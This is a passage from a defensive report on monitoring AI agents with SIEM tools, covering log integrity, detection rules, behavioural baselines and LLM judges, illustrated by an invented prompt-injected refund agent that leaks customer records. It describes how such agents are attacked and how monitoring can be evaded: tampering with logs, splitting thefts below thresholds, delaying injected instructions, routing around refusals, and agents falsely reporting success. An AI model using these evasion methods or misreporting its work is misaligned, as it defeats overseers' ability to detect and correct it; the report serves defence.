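Vendors disagree about where to connect the events that make up an attack. Hirschberg (2026), in *Integrating AI Agent Detection With SIEM*, argues for doing this before the SIEM receives them, in a runtime layer, which is software that watches the agent as it works. A SIEM typically groups events that share an account or machine and happen close together. But an agent uses the same account for legitimate work and for an attack, and a hidden instruction may sit in a document for hours before it takes effect. Hirschberg says that by the time the prompt, the tool call and the network connection reach the SIEM as separate log entries, there is no record of which caused which.

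Hirschberg also opposes sending only the anomalies. An analyst might receive an odd tool call, a new outbound connection and a jump in database reads within minutes, and would still have to work out whether they were part of one attack. He wants the SIEM to receive a finished case that includes the agent, prompt, tool, data and order of events. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells a runtime layer of this kind. He gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

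The argument for using the SIEM is that it covers many sources at once. Microsoft points out that a rule written for translated data works across products, including sources the customer connects later. AWS argues that keeping security records apart from operational ones limits what a team can understand about an attack. It also reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun to work together. Both companies sell services that store such data, so they too benefit if customers accept this argument.

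The SIEM is the better place to link the refund agent's events. The runtime layer could connect the ticket to the look-ups, but the token renewals and outgoing mail are in other systems' logs. A SIEM can match events on the ticket and trace IDs, however many hours apart they are, so it doesn't have to rely on a time window, which Hirschberg rightly considers a poor way to link them. His objection holds when no ID links the events. For example, if an agent stores a poisoned note in its memory on Monday and acts on it in a new session on Thursday, the two traces share no ID. Software that tracked where the note came from could link them.

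If the SOC sends only finished cases, though, the SIEM will have no events to search when an attack that the runtime layer missed comes to light a month later. A SOC that can afford it should send the individual security events as well as the finished cases.

### Protecting the log from the agent

Collecting an agent's log doesn't help if the agent can rewrite it before the collector reads it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who could only send messages to an agent could give the agent the ability to change existing log entries, not just add new ones. They used four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine, mostly with the recommended default settings. The attack succeeded within three attempts on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed on Nanobot.

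Two of the agents also had a security audit that checked add-ons for dangerous code, and the researchers evaded both audits. OpenClaw's audit searched for a risky command followed by brackets on the same line, so the researchers could evade it by writing the same command in another valid layout. Pirch and colleagues advise allowing only the runtime to write the log and sending the log to append-only or tamper-evident storage.

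Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion. Linux can make a single file append-only, but an administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, can remove that setting. A separate storage service with a locked retention period gives stronger protection, as long as the agent's credentials cannot unlock it. Entries waiting on the agent's machine are still exposed, which is a reason to forward them within seconds.

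Hash chaining makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Each log entry's fingerprint covers both its own content and the previous fingerprint:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

If the agent edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that entry 501 was built on. An attacker who can write to the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from 500 onwards, so the system also signs the entries with a key that the agent cannot access, or regularly copies the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

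Oswal and Cadeddu use such a chain for authorisation decisions and describe its limits. An operator who controls both the database and the signing key can alter past entries and sign them again, and only someone who had exported an earlier copy could prove the change. A set of entries can also pass every check despite being incomplete, for instance if the last hundred are missing. Signing each entry before the agent may act makes requests queue, but signing afterwards leaves a short period in which someone could alter the entry unnoticed.

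The pair also found that their checking program had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It raised an alarm only when it found a bad entry, so a disconnected checker looked the same as a healthy one. An organisation can guard against this by regularly planting a damaged entry in a test chain and checking that the alarm goes off.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything the agent did. If the refund agent's harness logs a false tool name, the chain preserves the false name. To find false or missing entries, the SOC still has to compare the harness's log with those of the database and the mail system.

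### What it costs to keep everything

Full traces are expensive to store mainly because the harness resends the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation to the model on every turn, and the trace records them each time.

Suppose the retailer runs thirty copies of the refund agent around the clock, each making 40 look-ups an hour, for a total of 28,800 look-ups a day. Each look-up produces three security events (harness, gateway and database) of 1.5 kilobytes each. The full trace adds two model calls per look-up, with 40 kilobytes of text each. The SIEM costs $4 per gigabyte ingested. These sizes and prices are invented, like the rest of the example.

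| | Security events | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Data per look-up | 4.5 KB | 80 KB |
| Data per day | 0.13 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Data per 30 days | 3.9 GB | 69 GB |
| SIEM charge per 30 days | $16 | $276 |

The security events take up about one-eighteenth as much space as the full traces, so the retailer can send all of them to the SIEM without sampling. It can keep the full traces in cheaper storage under the same trace IDs and fetch one when investigators need the text. Microsoft lists its table for agent events as eligible for its "basic" log plan, an intermediate option that costs less but restricts searching.

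The volume and cost depend heavily on how much each agent does. Hirschberg says a single production agent generates thousands of events an hour, but gives no measurement. At 3,000 an hour, the thirty copies would produce 97 gigabytes of security events in 30 days, at a cost of $389. Elastic's hooks logged far fewer events from coding agents, roughly 200 per machine a day. The two figures are hard to compare because Hirschberg also counts network connections.

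### Legal duties to log and to delete

The EU AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or has it developed under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

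High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that only handles small refunds probably falls outside the definition. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's article that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

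The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, limits record-keeping and already applies to the refund agent. It allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, so it does not give the retailer general permission to store customers' conversations. Iqbal recommends recording data about an exchange without its content. The compact security event fits that recommendation better than the full trace does, although the hashed customer numbers still count as personal data for as long as the retailer can link them to people.

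Deletion also conflicts with tamper-proof storage. If a chained entry contains a customer's name that the retailer has to erase, erasing it breaks the chain just as an attacker's edit would. The retailer can avoid this by keeping names and message text in a separate store and putting only a reference in the chained entry. It can then delete the customer's data without breaking the chain.

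## Detection by fixed rules

Once the refund agent's events are in the SIEM, the most direct way to find the theft is a rule that someone wrote in advance. A rule is a saved search with instructions for judging the results. The earlier example of three failed logins from one computer within a minute has all five of the usual parts:

- **Condition:** which events count (failed logins).
- **Grouping:** which events belong together (those from the same computer).
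- **Time window:** how far apart they may be (one minute).
- **Threshold:** how many it takes (three).
- **Severity:** how urgently the SOC should look (low, since people mistype passwords).

Some rules raise an alert after a single event. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes one that does so whenever an AI agent grants someone a sensitive role, which is a set of powerful permissions. The rule searches the audit log for calls to `SetIamPolicy`, the function that changes permissions, made from an agent's account. In the sample alert, an agent has made a user the administrator of the company's stored secrets. The alert's severity is medium or high, depending on the role. The rule works only if the agent has its own identity.

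Counting rules are easier to get wrong. *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) suggests an alert when one identity makes more than 100 requests a minute for over 30 seconds. The refund agent steals records at 20 a minute, so this rule would miss the theft. Another of Kale's rules counts the services that one identity contacts within 60 seconds. His table sets the limit at more than three, but his instructions set it at three or more. An ordinary refund uses the ticket, order and mail systems, and the theft uses the ticket, customer and mail systems. If the sub-agent shares the refund agent's identity, a limit of three or more flags both the refund and the theft, while a limit of more than three flags neither. Kale presents the numbers as starting points and tells readers to adjust them after a week.

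A rule can also group log entries incorrectly. One of Kale's queries counts identical lines from the log of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, but each line includes the time of the request. If an agent read production secrets at 47 different moments, the query would count each read separately instead of producing one line with a count of 47. The query also shows only the first 20 lines, so most of the reads would not appear.

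### Signals that need no baseline

A fixed rule can work without a history of the agent's behaviour because it compares an action with a written limit. The retailer knows before the refund agent's first day which tools the agent needs and that it has no reason to create accounts, so rules based on those limits work from the first hour. They also keep working after a model update and apply to a copy of the agent that exists for only one task.

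| Signal | Record it needs | Usual innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or type of data outside the agent's declared purpose | Gateway or harness log, and a list of what the agent may use | The agent's job changed and nobody updated the list |
| Access to stored credentials | Kernel records, or the log of the secrets store | The agent is fixing a failed login |
| Use of a decoy credential | Log of the service that checks the credential | A security scanner tests the key |
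| Traffic to an unapproved destination | Gateway, network or mail log | A supplier has changed its address |
| Repeated refusals, then success elsewhere | Refusals and successes from the gateway and the services | A permission is wrong and the agent finds a legitimate alternative |
| New account or permission grant | Identity provider's log or cloud audit log | Setting up accounts is the agent's job |
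| Activity after the task has ended | Harness's end-of-task record and the services' logs | A queued job or a retry |
| Gap in the agent's logs while its token is in use | Harness log and the services' logs, matched by token ID | The collector has crashed or is running late |

A list of permitted tools goes out of date quickly. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including ones that delete files and workflow logs, and that almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers automatically enable any tools a server adds. An alert about an unlisted tool may therefore mean only that the server was updated. The SOC should still look at it, because the agent may have gained the ability to delete things without anyone approving the change.

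Kale also suggests checking where stored credentials are used. If a key belongs to one machine, its use from any other address is suspicious, though it may be innocent if another internal service shares the key. This check is particularly useful for bearer tokens and API keys.

The rule about activity after a task ends would raise a false alert every time one of the retailer's refund batches ran, because the refund agent queues them on purpose. The retailer could exempt the whole queue, but then an attacker could hide work there. A better exemption would cover only refund jobs that the agent queued before its task ended and that stay below the usual amount.

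The SIEM can find gaps in the agent's logs by matching events from the harness and the business services on the token ID. For example, it could raise an alert if the business services log ten requests under token `tok-5c1` in ten minutes and the harness logs none. This would catch an agent that had switched off its own logging, or a thief using a copied token on another machine. The ten-minute window allows for records that arrive late.

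### Records of refused actions

Docker (2026), which sells controls for agents, points out that a policy check can allow an action, deny it or hold it for a person to decide. Docker argues that a log collector can reconstruct only the allowed actions, because a refused call never runs and so leaves no output. This is somewhat overstated, since the harness may log the model's request even if the call fails, and services often log the requests they turn away. But if a gateway blocks a call, the service behind it never receives the request and so can't log it.

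Refusals can reveal an attack before it does any damage. Suppose the hidden instructions first tell the refund agent to export the whole customer table. The gateway refuses, and the agent starts reading records one at a time instead. The refused export is the earliest sign of the theft. Kale's Kubernetes query would discard a refusal like this because it keeps only successful requests.

Agents also run into many refusals during harmless work. Errico and colleagues note that developers want agents to try another approach after an error, and that agents may keep attempting a blocked operation by other routes. Alerting on every retry would overwhelm the SOC. A narrower rule could alert only when an agent obtains data it had just been refused. Docker's own records would be of limited use for this because they leave out prompts, output and parameter values.

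### Decoys

A decoy credential is a key or password that gives no access and that no program has reason to use. The SOC leaves it where a thief would look, such as a configuration file on the agent's machine, and raises an alert when anyone tries to log in with it. Only a login attempt should trigger the alert, because backup software and ordinary file searches also read such files. An agent may try the decoy without an attacker's involvement, for instance when its own login fails and it looks for another, and the SOC would want to know about that too.

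Decoy customer records might catch the refund agent where a decoy credential would not, because the agent can steal everything with the token it already has. Suppose 500 of the retailer's 100,000 customer records belong to invented people who never write in. An agent that reads records at random will reach one after about 200 look-ups on average, or ten minutes into the theft. The chance of reading 1,200 records without reaching a decoy is about 0.2%. The database must log reads, and the rule must exempt backups and other jobs that read every record.

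### Google's detectors for agents

Google sells a ready-made set of rules for agents that run on its hosting service, Agent Runtime. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* labels the detectors "Preview" and divides them into two groups. Google Cloud now lists 39 runtime detectors, which use a watcher process to observe the programs, scripts and software libraries in the agent's environment. It also lists 20 control-plane detectors, which search logs and are part of a related service, Event Threat Detection.

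| Source | Examples of what Google detects |
|---|---|
| Watcher process | Searches for passwords and keys, malicious code, bulk deletion, cryptocurrency mining |
| Agent Runtime logs | Port scanning, fetching a service account's token |
| Administrative audit logs | Repeated refusals, sensitive role grants |
| Identity data-access logs | An agent checking its own permissions or creating tokens for other accounts |
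| BigQuery and Cloud SQL logs | Copying data to storage that is public or outside the organisation |

These sources are not equally reliable. The Agent Runtime logs contain what the agent's software prints, so a compromised agent might be able to leave things out. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, by which time the refund agent could have read 20 records. It also saves its observations only when it finds an incident, so investigators cannot search them later for an attack it missed.

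The severity ratings are another weak point. Of the 14 control-plane detectors in the overview, nine always produce low-severity alerts by default. Exporting data from Cloud SQL to storage outside the organisation is rated high severity, but extracting it from BigQuery to outside storage is rated low. A SOC that reads only high-severity alerts would miss the BigQuery extraction.

Many of the detectors adapt existing ones. Google Cloud's *Initial Access* describes a rule about repeated refusals for any kind of account, and the agent version applies the same idea to agents' identities. It counts only attempted changes, so it would ignore the refund agent's refused export, which is a read. Newer detectors look for malicious "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Google added these detectors in August, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center* (2026), and defines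 a malicious skill as a harmful program file that its threat intelligence has tagged as a skill. A skill made up only of harmful written instructions appears to fall outside that definition.

These detectors would probably miss the refund agent. It runs no unusual program and creates no tokens for other accounts. It reads customer records one at a time through an approved tool and sends the results by email, so it never performs the database exports that Google's rules detect.

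### Joining harmless events

Each step of the refund agent's theft could also be part of its normal work. A correlation rule raises an alert only when several events occur together or in a particular order. Google Cloud's *Predefined detection rules* include one that fires when an agent's environment shows both a malicious web address and a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands. Google Cloud's *Correlated Threats overview* claims that combining alerts makes them more reliable, but gives no figures.

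Each of Google's two events is suspicious on its own, but the refund agent's events are not. Errico and colleagues describe the pattern to look for, in which an agent takes instructions from one system, collects private data from a second and sends it out through a third. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls the combination of untrusted content, private data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The refund agent always has all three, so the rule has to be based on what the agent does with them.

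This rule covers one ticket at a time:

```
rule "external ticket, bulk customer read, outside mail"
  every 5 minutes, search the last 15 minutes
  group events by trace_id

  ticket = first "read_ticket" event
           where the ticket came from outside the company

  reads  = all "lookup_customer" events after ticket

  bulk   = the moment when reads first includes
           10 different customers

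  mail   = first "send_mail" event after bulk
           where the recipient is outside the company

  if ticket, bulk and mail all exist:
      raise one high-severity alert for this trace
      show ticket_id, credential_uid and recipient
```

The threshold of ten can be set without statistics because a refund ticket normally concerns one customer. The rule counts different customers, so duplicate records and repeated look-ups of the same person don't raise the count. It also covers mail to the person who sent the ticket, since an attacker may have asked for the data to be sent to that address.

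| Time | Event | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:58 | The agent reads ticket T-88213 | Meets the ticket condition |
| 14:01:01 | It looks up the first customer | One customer counted |
| 14:01:28 | It looks up the tenth customer | Meets the bulk-read condition |
| 14:02:05 | The sub-agent emails out the first 20 records | Meets the mail condition |
| 14:05:00 | The SIEM runs the rule | Raises the alert |

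By 14:05, the agent has read 80 records and the sub-agent has sent out 60 of them, at 20 a minute. A SIEM that checks events as they arrive could raise the alert seconds after the first email, when 20 records had been sent. A rule that did not require an email could raise the alert before any records left the company, but it would also flag the reads needed for a business customer's ticket about a dozen staff accounts. The retailer could use both versions, with a medium-severity alert for the bulk read and a high-severity one if an email follows.

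The rule works only if the sub-agent's email has the same trace ID as the bulk read. If the sub-agent starts a new trace, the SIEM doesn't connect the two events and raises no alert. Grouping events by ticket ID would fix this if the refund agent passes the ticket ID to the sub-agent.

Errico and colleagues instead suggest having the SIEM detect when an agent sends data to an address that recently appeared in a malicious ticket. The retailer could look for recipients whose address appears in the ticket but not in the customer's account. That would work even for a small theft, but the collector would have to extract addresses from the ticket text.

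### Mapping rules to MITRE ATLAS

Security teams often label their rules with the attack techniques they are meant to detect, so they can see which techniques have no rule. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of techniques against AI systems, now at version 2026.07. It gives each technique a maturity rating. "Demonstrated" means testers have shown it working on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

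| ATLAS technique | Rating | Part of the retailer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Demonstrated | Reading an external ticket |
| Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Demonstrated | Looking up ten different customers |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Realized | Sending mail outside the company |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Demonstrated | Separate rules for stored and decoy credentials |

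MITRE's catalogue fits the refund agent closely. It names ticketing systems among the places where an attacker can plant a prompt, and email among the ways an agent's tools can carry data out. But it only describes attacks, so the defender has to choose the thresholds and log fields. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, offers little more. Its page on *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* links the technique to no artefacts, the files, messages and other traces that a defender could examine. A label shows only that a rule exists, and the SOC has to replay the attack to learn whether the rule works.

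### What fixed rules miss

A fixed rule catches only the behavior its author anticipated. An attacker who knew or guessed the threshold of ten could ask for nine customers per ticket and send 134 tickets to get 1,200 records. Each ticket would have its own trace, so the rule would never fire. A second rule that counted customers per recipient would catch this, unless the attacker also changed the recipient address each time.

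Time windows have a similar weakness. In the ATLAS technique Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, the attacker tells the agent to wait for a later event, such as a user's next request. The ticket could then arrive more than 15 minutes before the theft begins, outside the window. Iqbal warns that attackers can also spread data access across several agents or sessions. A longer window would help, but it would slow searches and group together more unrelated events.

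Rules about declared purpose also fail for agents nobody has declared. In an audit at a large company, Kale found unauthorised tools for building agents that held passwords to production databases. The security team did not know they existed, so it could not have listed their permitted actions.

Harmful behaviour is hardest for fixed rules to detect when the agent stays within its permissions. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that makes valid tool calls and follows every policy, but combines the calls in a way that discloses sensitive data or gets around a safeguard. The waiting-list agent described earlier is a similar case. The refund agent could also pay small refunds to people who were owed nothing. Each payment would use an approved tool and stay below the limit, and the tickets would look like any others. A rule could catch these payments only if it checked whether the customer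 was entitled to the money, and the retailer left that judgement to the agent.

Stricter limits would catch some of this but cause more false alarms. Kale gives the example of an agent whose job involves handling large amounts of data. A rule that flags every request over one megabyte would go off every day, and the team would learn to ignore it. He recommends replacing such limits by comparing each agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour.

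## Detection by departure from normal behaviour

Kale recommends comparing an agent with its own past. To do this, a SOC needs a baseline, which the SIEM can build from records it already holds. Vendors have long sold this for human users as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), and several now offer it for agents. Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* reports Exabeam's claim that it was the first to do so, in September 2025. Hunt, the chief product officer of Securonix, says that an agent's activity settles into a pattern of familiar files, users and tools. In a post for Splunk, Sharad promises a session that ends with the company's product catching a simulated attack. None of these sources gives a detection rate (the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert) or a false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that do), so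 these remain sales claims.

### Counts and rates

The simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation. The SIEM scores each new hour by how many standard deviations it lies from the average:

z = (count − mean) / standard deviation

For the refund agent, an alert set at three standard deviations above the average goes off when the agent exceeds 40 + 3 × 8 = 64 look-ups an hour. During the theft, the agent makes at least 1,200 look-ups an hour, which is at least 145 standard deviations above the average.

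The SIEM has to keep a running count of look-ups over the past 60 minutes, because a count taken at the end of each hour could come after all 1,200 records have been stolen. If the running count already includes the agent's usual 40 look-ups, the 25th stolen record takes it past 64, about 75 seconds into the theft.

If hourly counts follow a bell curve, about one innocent hour in 740 exceeds the threshold. Thirty copies of the agent working around the clock produce 720 hours of activity a day, so this one measure would raise about one false alarm a day. Real traffic usually fits the curve less closely. Refund requests bunch together after a sale or a faulty delivery, and a SOC would want separate averages for different times of day and days of the week.

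The same method works for other quantities, such as the amount of data sent or the number of different recipients. Hunt's examples include tools the agent rarely uses and activity at unusual times. Counting each kind of look-up separately also helps. Suppose the refund agent normally looks up 40 orders but only two customers an hour. If thirty copies share the theft at 40 customer records an hour each, each copy's total looks normal, but its customer look-ups are twenty times the usual figure.

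### Comparison with similar agents

Comparing an agent only with its own history can cause false alarms on unusual days. If a sale doubles the number of refund requests, all thirty copies exceed 64 look-ups and the SOC gets thirty false alarms. Comparing each copy with the other 29 at the same moment avoids this, because the sale raises the count for all of them. A single copy that makes 1,200 look-ups still stands out. The comparison fails if the same poisoned text reaches every copy, because they then all misbehave together and none stands out.

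*Hodoscope* (2026) presents a research tool that compares groups of agents and picks out actions that are unusually common in one group. It needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour. The researchers used it to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming test. Agents could recover the correct code from the project's history, which had inflated the scores of five models. The tool only shows a person where to look, so the researchers had to recognise the copying as cheating themselves.

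### The order of tool calls

Counts ignore order. A transition model records how often each tool follows each other tool in past sessions. It estimates the probability of a whole sequence of calls *a*₁ to *a*ₙ by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = P(*a*₁) × P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *a*ₙ₋₁)

Here P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) means the probability that the agent calls tool *a*₂ straight after tool *a*₁. Long sequences always have low probabilities, so the usual score is the average "surprise" per transition, measured in bits:

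surprise = −[log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ P(*a*ₙ | *a*ₙ₋₁)] / (*n* − 1)

The table compares an ordinary refund with the first four calls of the theft, using invented probabilities. Both start with `read_ticket`.

| | Second call | Third call | Fourth call | Product | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | `lookup_order`, 0.90 | `issue_refund`, 0.60 | `send_mail`, 0.80 | 0.432 | 0.4 bits |
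| Theft | `lookup_customer`, 0.05 | `lookup_customer`, 0.02 | `lookup_customer`, 0.02 | 0.00002 | 5.2 bits |

The theft's opening is about 20,000 times less probable than the refund, and the model can detect this after three customer records, before any mail is sent. A transition that has never occurred would have zero probability and infinite surprise, so builders normally give unseen transitions a small probability.

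Real agents are less predictable than this example. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents label each tool call with its purpose. In 197 runs by a Qwen model, a check directly followed 73% of the agent's code changes. The other 27% each have a surprise of only 1.9 bits, too little to justify an alarm. The agent also chooses the labels, so a compromised agent could mislabel its calls.

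*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a transition model from past traces and uses it to estimate the chance that an agent will later reach an unsafe state, so an alert could come before the harm. Its tests covered autonomous vehicles and household agents, not business software.

This kind of model takes only one previous step into account. An agent that writes reports might query a database, create a document and email it every day. A thief could use the same three steps with different data and a different recipient, and the model would not flag them as unusual.

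### Graph methods

A session can also be drawn as a graph, with tool calls as points and lines connecting related calls. Requiring whole sequences to match exactly is too strict because one extra call makes two otherwise identical runs count as different, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out. The paper instead merges equivalent states from several runs into one graph and compares the agent's choices at each shared state. This method measures consistency and does not detect attacks.

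*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from past traces which tools an agent calls early, which it calls late, and which it can call in either order. One test agent, which directs patients to hospital departments, first calls tools that analyse the symptoms, then the department tools in any order. The detector splits each trace into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace raises an alert if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit breaks its conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would break a condition even if the calls were in a normal order.

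This detector depends heavily on learning the order of tools. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, 96.7% of its alerts in the hospital test were correct, but without the step that learns this order, the figure fell to 65.0%.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found much less benefit from graphs. His graphs linked consecutive calls, and also linked a call to a later one if text from the first tool's answer reappeared in the later request. For the refund agent, the second kind of link could connect a customer look-up to an outgoing email. He compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best graph detector reached 0.917, and a similar detector without the graph reached 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method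 that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 without any graph.

Differences between the attacks explain much of the disagreement. In Zavrak's main data set, an attacker altered what the agent sent to its tools or what they returned, which mostly left the choice and order of tools unchanged. A detector given only tool names, the length of the answers and a hash of the arguments scored just 0.64. By contrast, in half of Liu and colleagues' anomalies, the agent took a path it had never taken before.

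Zavrak's finding also makes the choice of what to log more important. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the arguments and results that his best detectors relied on. The counts would still reveal the refund agent's theft, but they might miss a theft that replaced a recipient's address.

### A language model as judge

A SOC can also give a second language model the agent's job description, the ticket and the list of tool calls, and ask whether the calls fit the task. This needs no history of the agent's behaviour, so even on the agent's first day, a capable model should be able to flag that it retrieved 20 customers' records to refund one customer. *TrajAD* (2026) uses such a model to check the agent's steps at intervals during a run, and stops the agent before its next step if the model finds an anomaly.

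*SafetyDrift* (2026) tested two judges that took more than 600 milliseconds per step, and calls that delay impractical at scale. It would hardly matter for the refund agent, because each copy normally makes one look-up every 90 seconds and a judge that reads records in the SIEM doesn't hold up the agent anyway. The cost of reading every step may be a bigger obstacle.

A judge should not rely on the agent's own account of what it has done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined cases where an agent announced success but an automatic check showed that it had failed. Agents made such false claims in 45% of failures in simulated airline customer service and 48% in retail, but in 3% in telecoms support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. These false claims were mistakes rather than attacks, but they could still fool a judge that relied on the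 agent's closing message.

Giving a judge a description of normal behaviour seems to help. In Liu and colleagues' hospital test, DeepSeek-V3 caught 77.7% of the abnormal traces on its own and 96.3% as part of their detector.

### Are agents regular enough?

All these methods except the judge assume that normal behaviour is regular enough to describe. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents are more predictable than people in some respects because they work towards programmed objectives. Errico and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that nobody can determine in advance exactly which tools an agent will call, and they regard this as a core feature of agents rather than a flaw.

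The best evidence that agents behave regularly comes from deployed systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed systems followed steps that developers had largely set in advance. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. *AgentAssay* (2026) claims, based on preliminary experiments, that an agent with a fixed prompt and set of tools has a behavioural "fingerprint" that varies little between runs.

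Results from repeated tests are more mixed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 office tasks to six models and ran each combination ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

| | Similarity of tool order | Similarity of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |
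| Clearly specified tasks | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous tasks | 0.79 | 0.52 |

A score of 1 means that every run was the same. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, but often with different arguments. Much of that variation was harmless, such as a differently worded search, and it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. But it can also hide an attack because, as Zavrak notes, a single altered argument may fall within normal variation. One of his graph detectors caught 82% of the sessions in which the attacker changed only the tools' answers, but 37% of those in which the attacker changed only the arguments.

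*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found variation in the order of actions. The average number of different action sequences for the same task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. But regular behaviour isn't necessarily good behaviour. On hard tasks, the agent acted consistently in 61 combinations of task and model, and its answer was wrong in 52 of them.

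Agents also leave patterns in their communications. Dangol found in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) that an eavesdropper who sees only which agents contact each other, when, and how much data they exchange can identify the type of task about six times as often as random guessing would. But traffic from ordinary business software was at least as easy to interpret, and the method failed on workflows with a new structure.

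The dispute therefore arises partly because people have different agents in mind. A baseline should suit the refund agent well because it has one job and a handful of tools. It would suit a general office assistant that takes vague requests from hundreds of people much less well, and there a SOC would do better to rely on fixed limits and a judge that is given the current request.

### When the baseline moves

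Changing an agent's model can abruptly change its baseline. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) compared how coding agents moved from one tool to the next. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to alternate between editing and testing, while those using weaker models tended to alternate between listing folders and reading files. A transition model trained on either pattern could flag the other as suspicious. Yagubyan's six models also differed, with tool-order scores from 0.71 to 0.92.

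A SOC can limit the damage by keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model, prompt and tools. The retailer can run a new version of the agent on a thousand old tickets in a test environment to see how it behaves before releasing it, which no employer can do with a new member of staff. The test tickets have to resemble the real ones, though, and if an outside company hosts the model, the retailer may not hear about every update.

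The same test runs can provide a history of behaviour for a new agent. Otherwise, the SIEM system can compare the agent with the baseline for agents that do the same job until it has built up its own. Using a shared baseline is the only practical option for copies that exist for a single task.

Slow change is harder to handle. Suppose the SIEM recalculates the refund agent's average every week, and hidden instructions in the agent's memory make it read two more customer records an hour each week. Each week looks almost the same as the last. After a year, the average has risen to 144 look-ups an hour and the alert threshold to 168, and the agent is stealing 104 records an hour. The SOC can prevent this by also comparing the agent with a fixed baseline from a period it has checked. By then, the original threshold of 64 would have been triggering alerts constantly.

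Liu and colleagues' detector has a related weakness. By design, new data can add to the behaviour it classifies as normal but never remove any. If its training traces include one successful attack, it will classify that pattern as normal until someone rebuilds the model.

Some drift also spans many sessions, each of which looks harmless. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that detecting it requires baselines that persist across sessions, which current agent frameworks don't maintain. A SIEM can maintain them because it keeps records long after a session ends. The survey considers backdoors in a model's weights undetectable by this approach. They cause no unusual behaviour before the trigger, and afterwards a monitor that doesn't know the trigger cannot tell the response from intended behaviour. That seems too pessimistic when the triggered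 action is unusual, such as a bulk export, but it holds when the action looks routine.

Hunt acknowledges that a deviation may mean misuse, a compromised agent, a configuration error or simply a new use for the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests judging drift against the agent's current goal. If the retailer asks the refund agent to handle a product recall, a sudden rise in customer look-ups makes sense.

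### Tests on agent traces

Four research projects give an idea of how well such detectors work. Liu and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so the table gives rates inferred from their other figures, assuming the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. The table uses their results with DeepSeek-V3 and Zavrak's results with XGBoost.

| Test | Harmful and harmless sessions | Harmful behaviour | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
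|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, hospital agent | 300 and 300 | Wrong order of calls, or wrong content in a normal order | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 300 and 300 | The same | 93.3% | 7.0% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval data | 3,797 and 605, part of them for testing | Altered tool inputs and outputs | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench data | 497 and 502, part of them for testing | Prompt injection, malicious tools and others | 64.3% | 27.4% |
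| *SafetyDrift*, judge with recent context | 38 and 34 | Safety violations | 57.9% | 47.1% |
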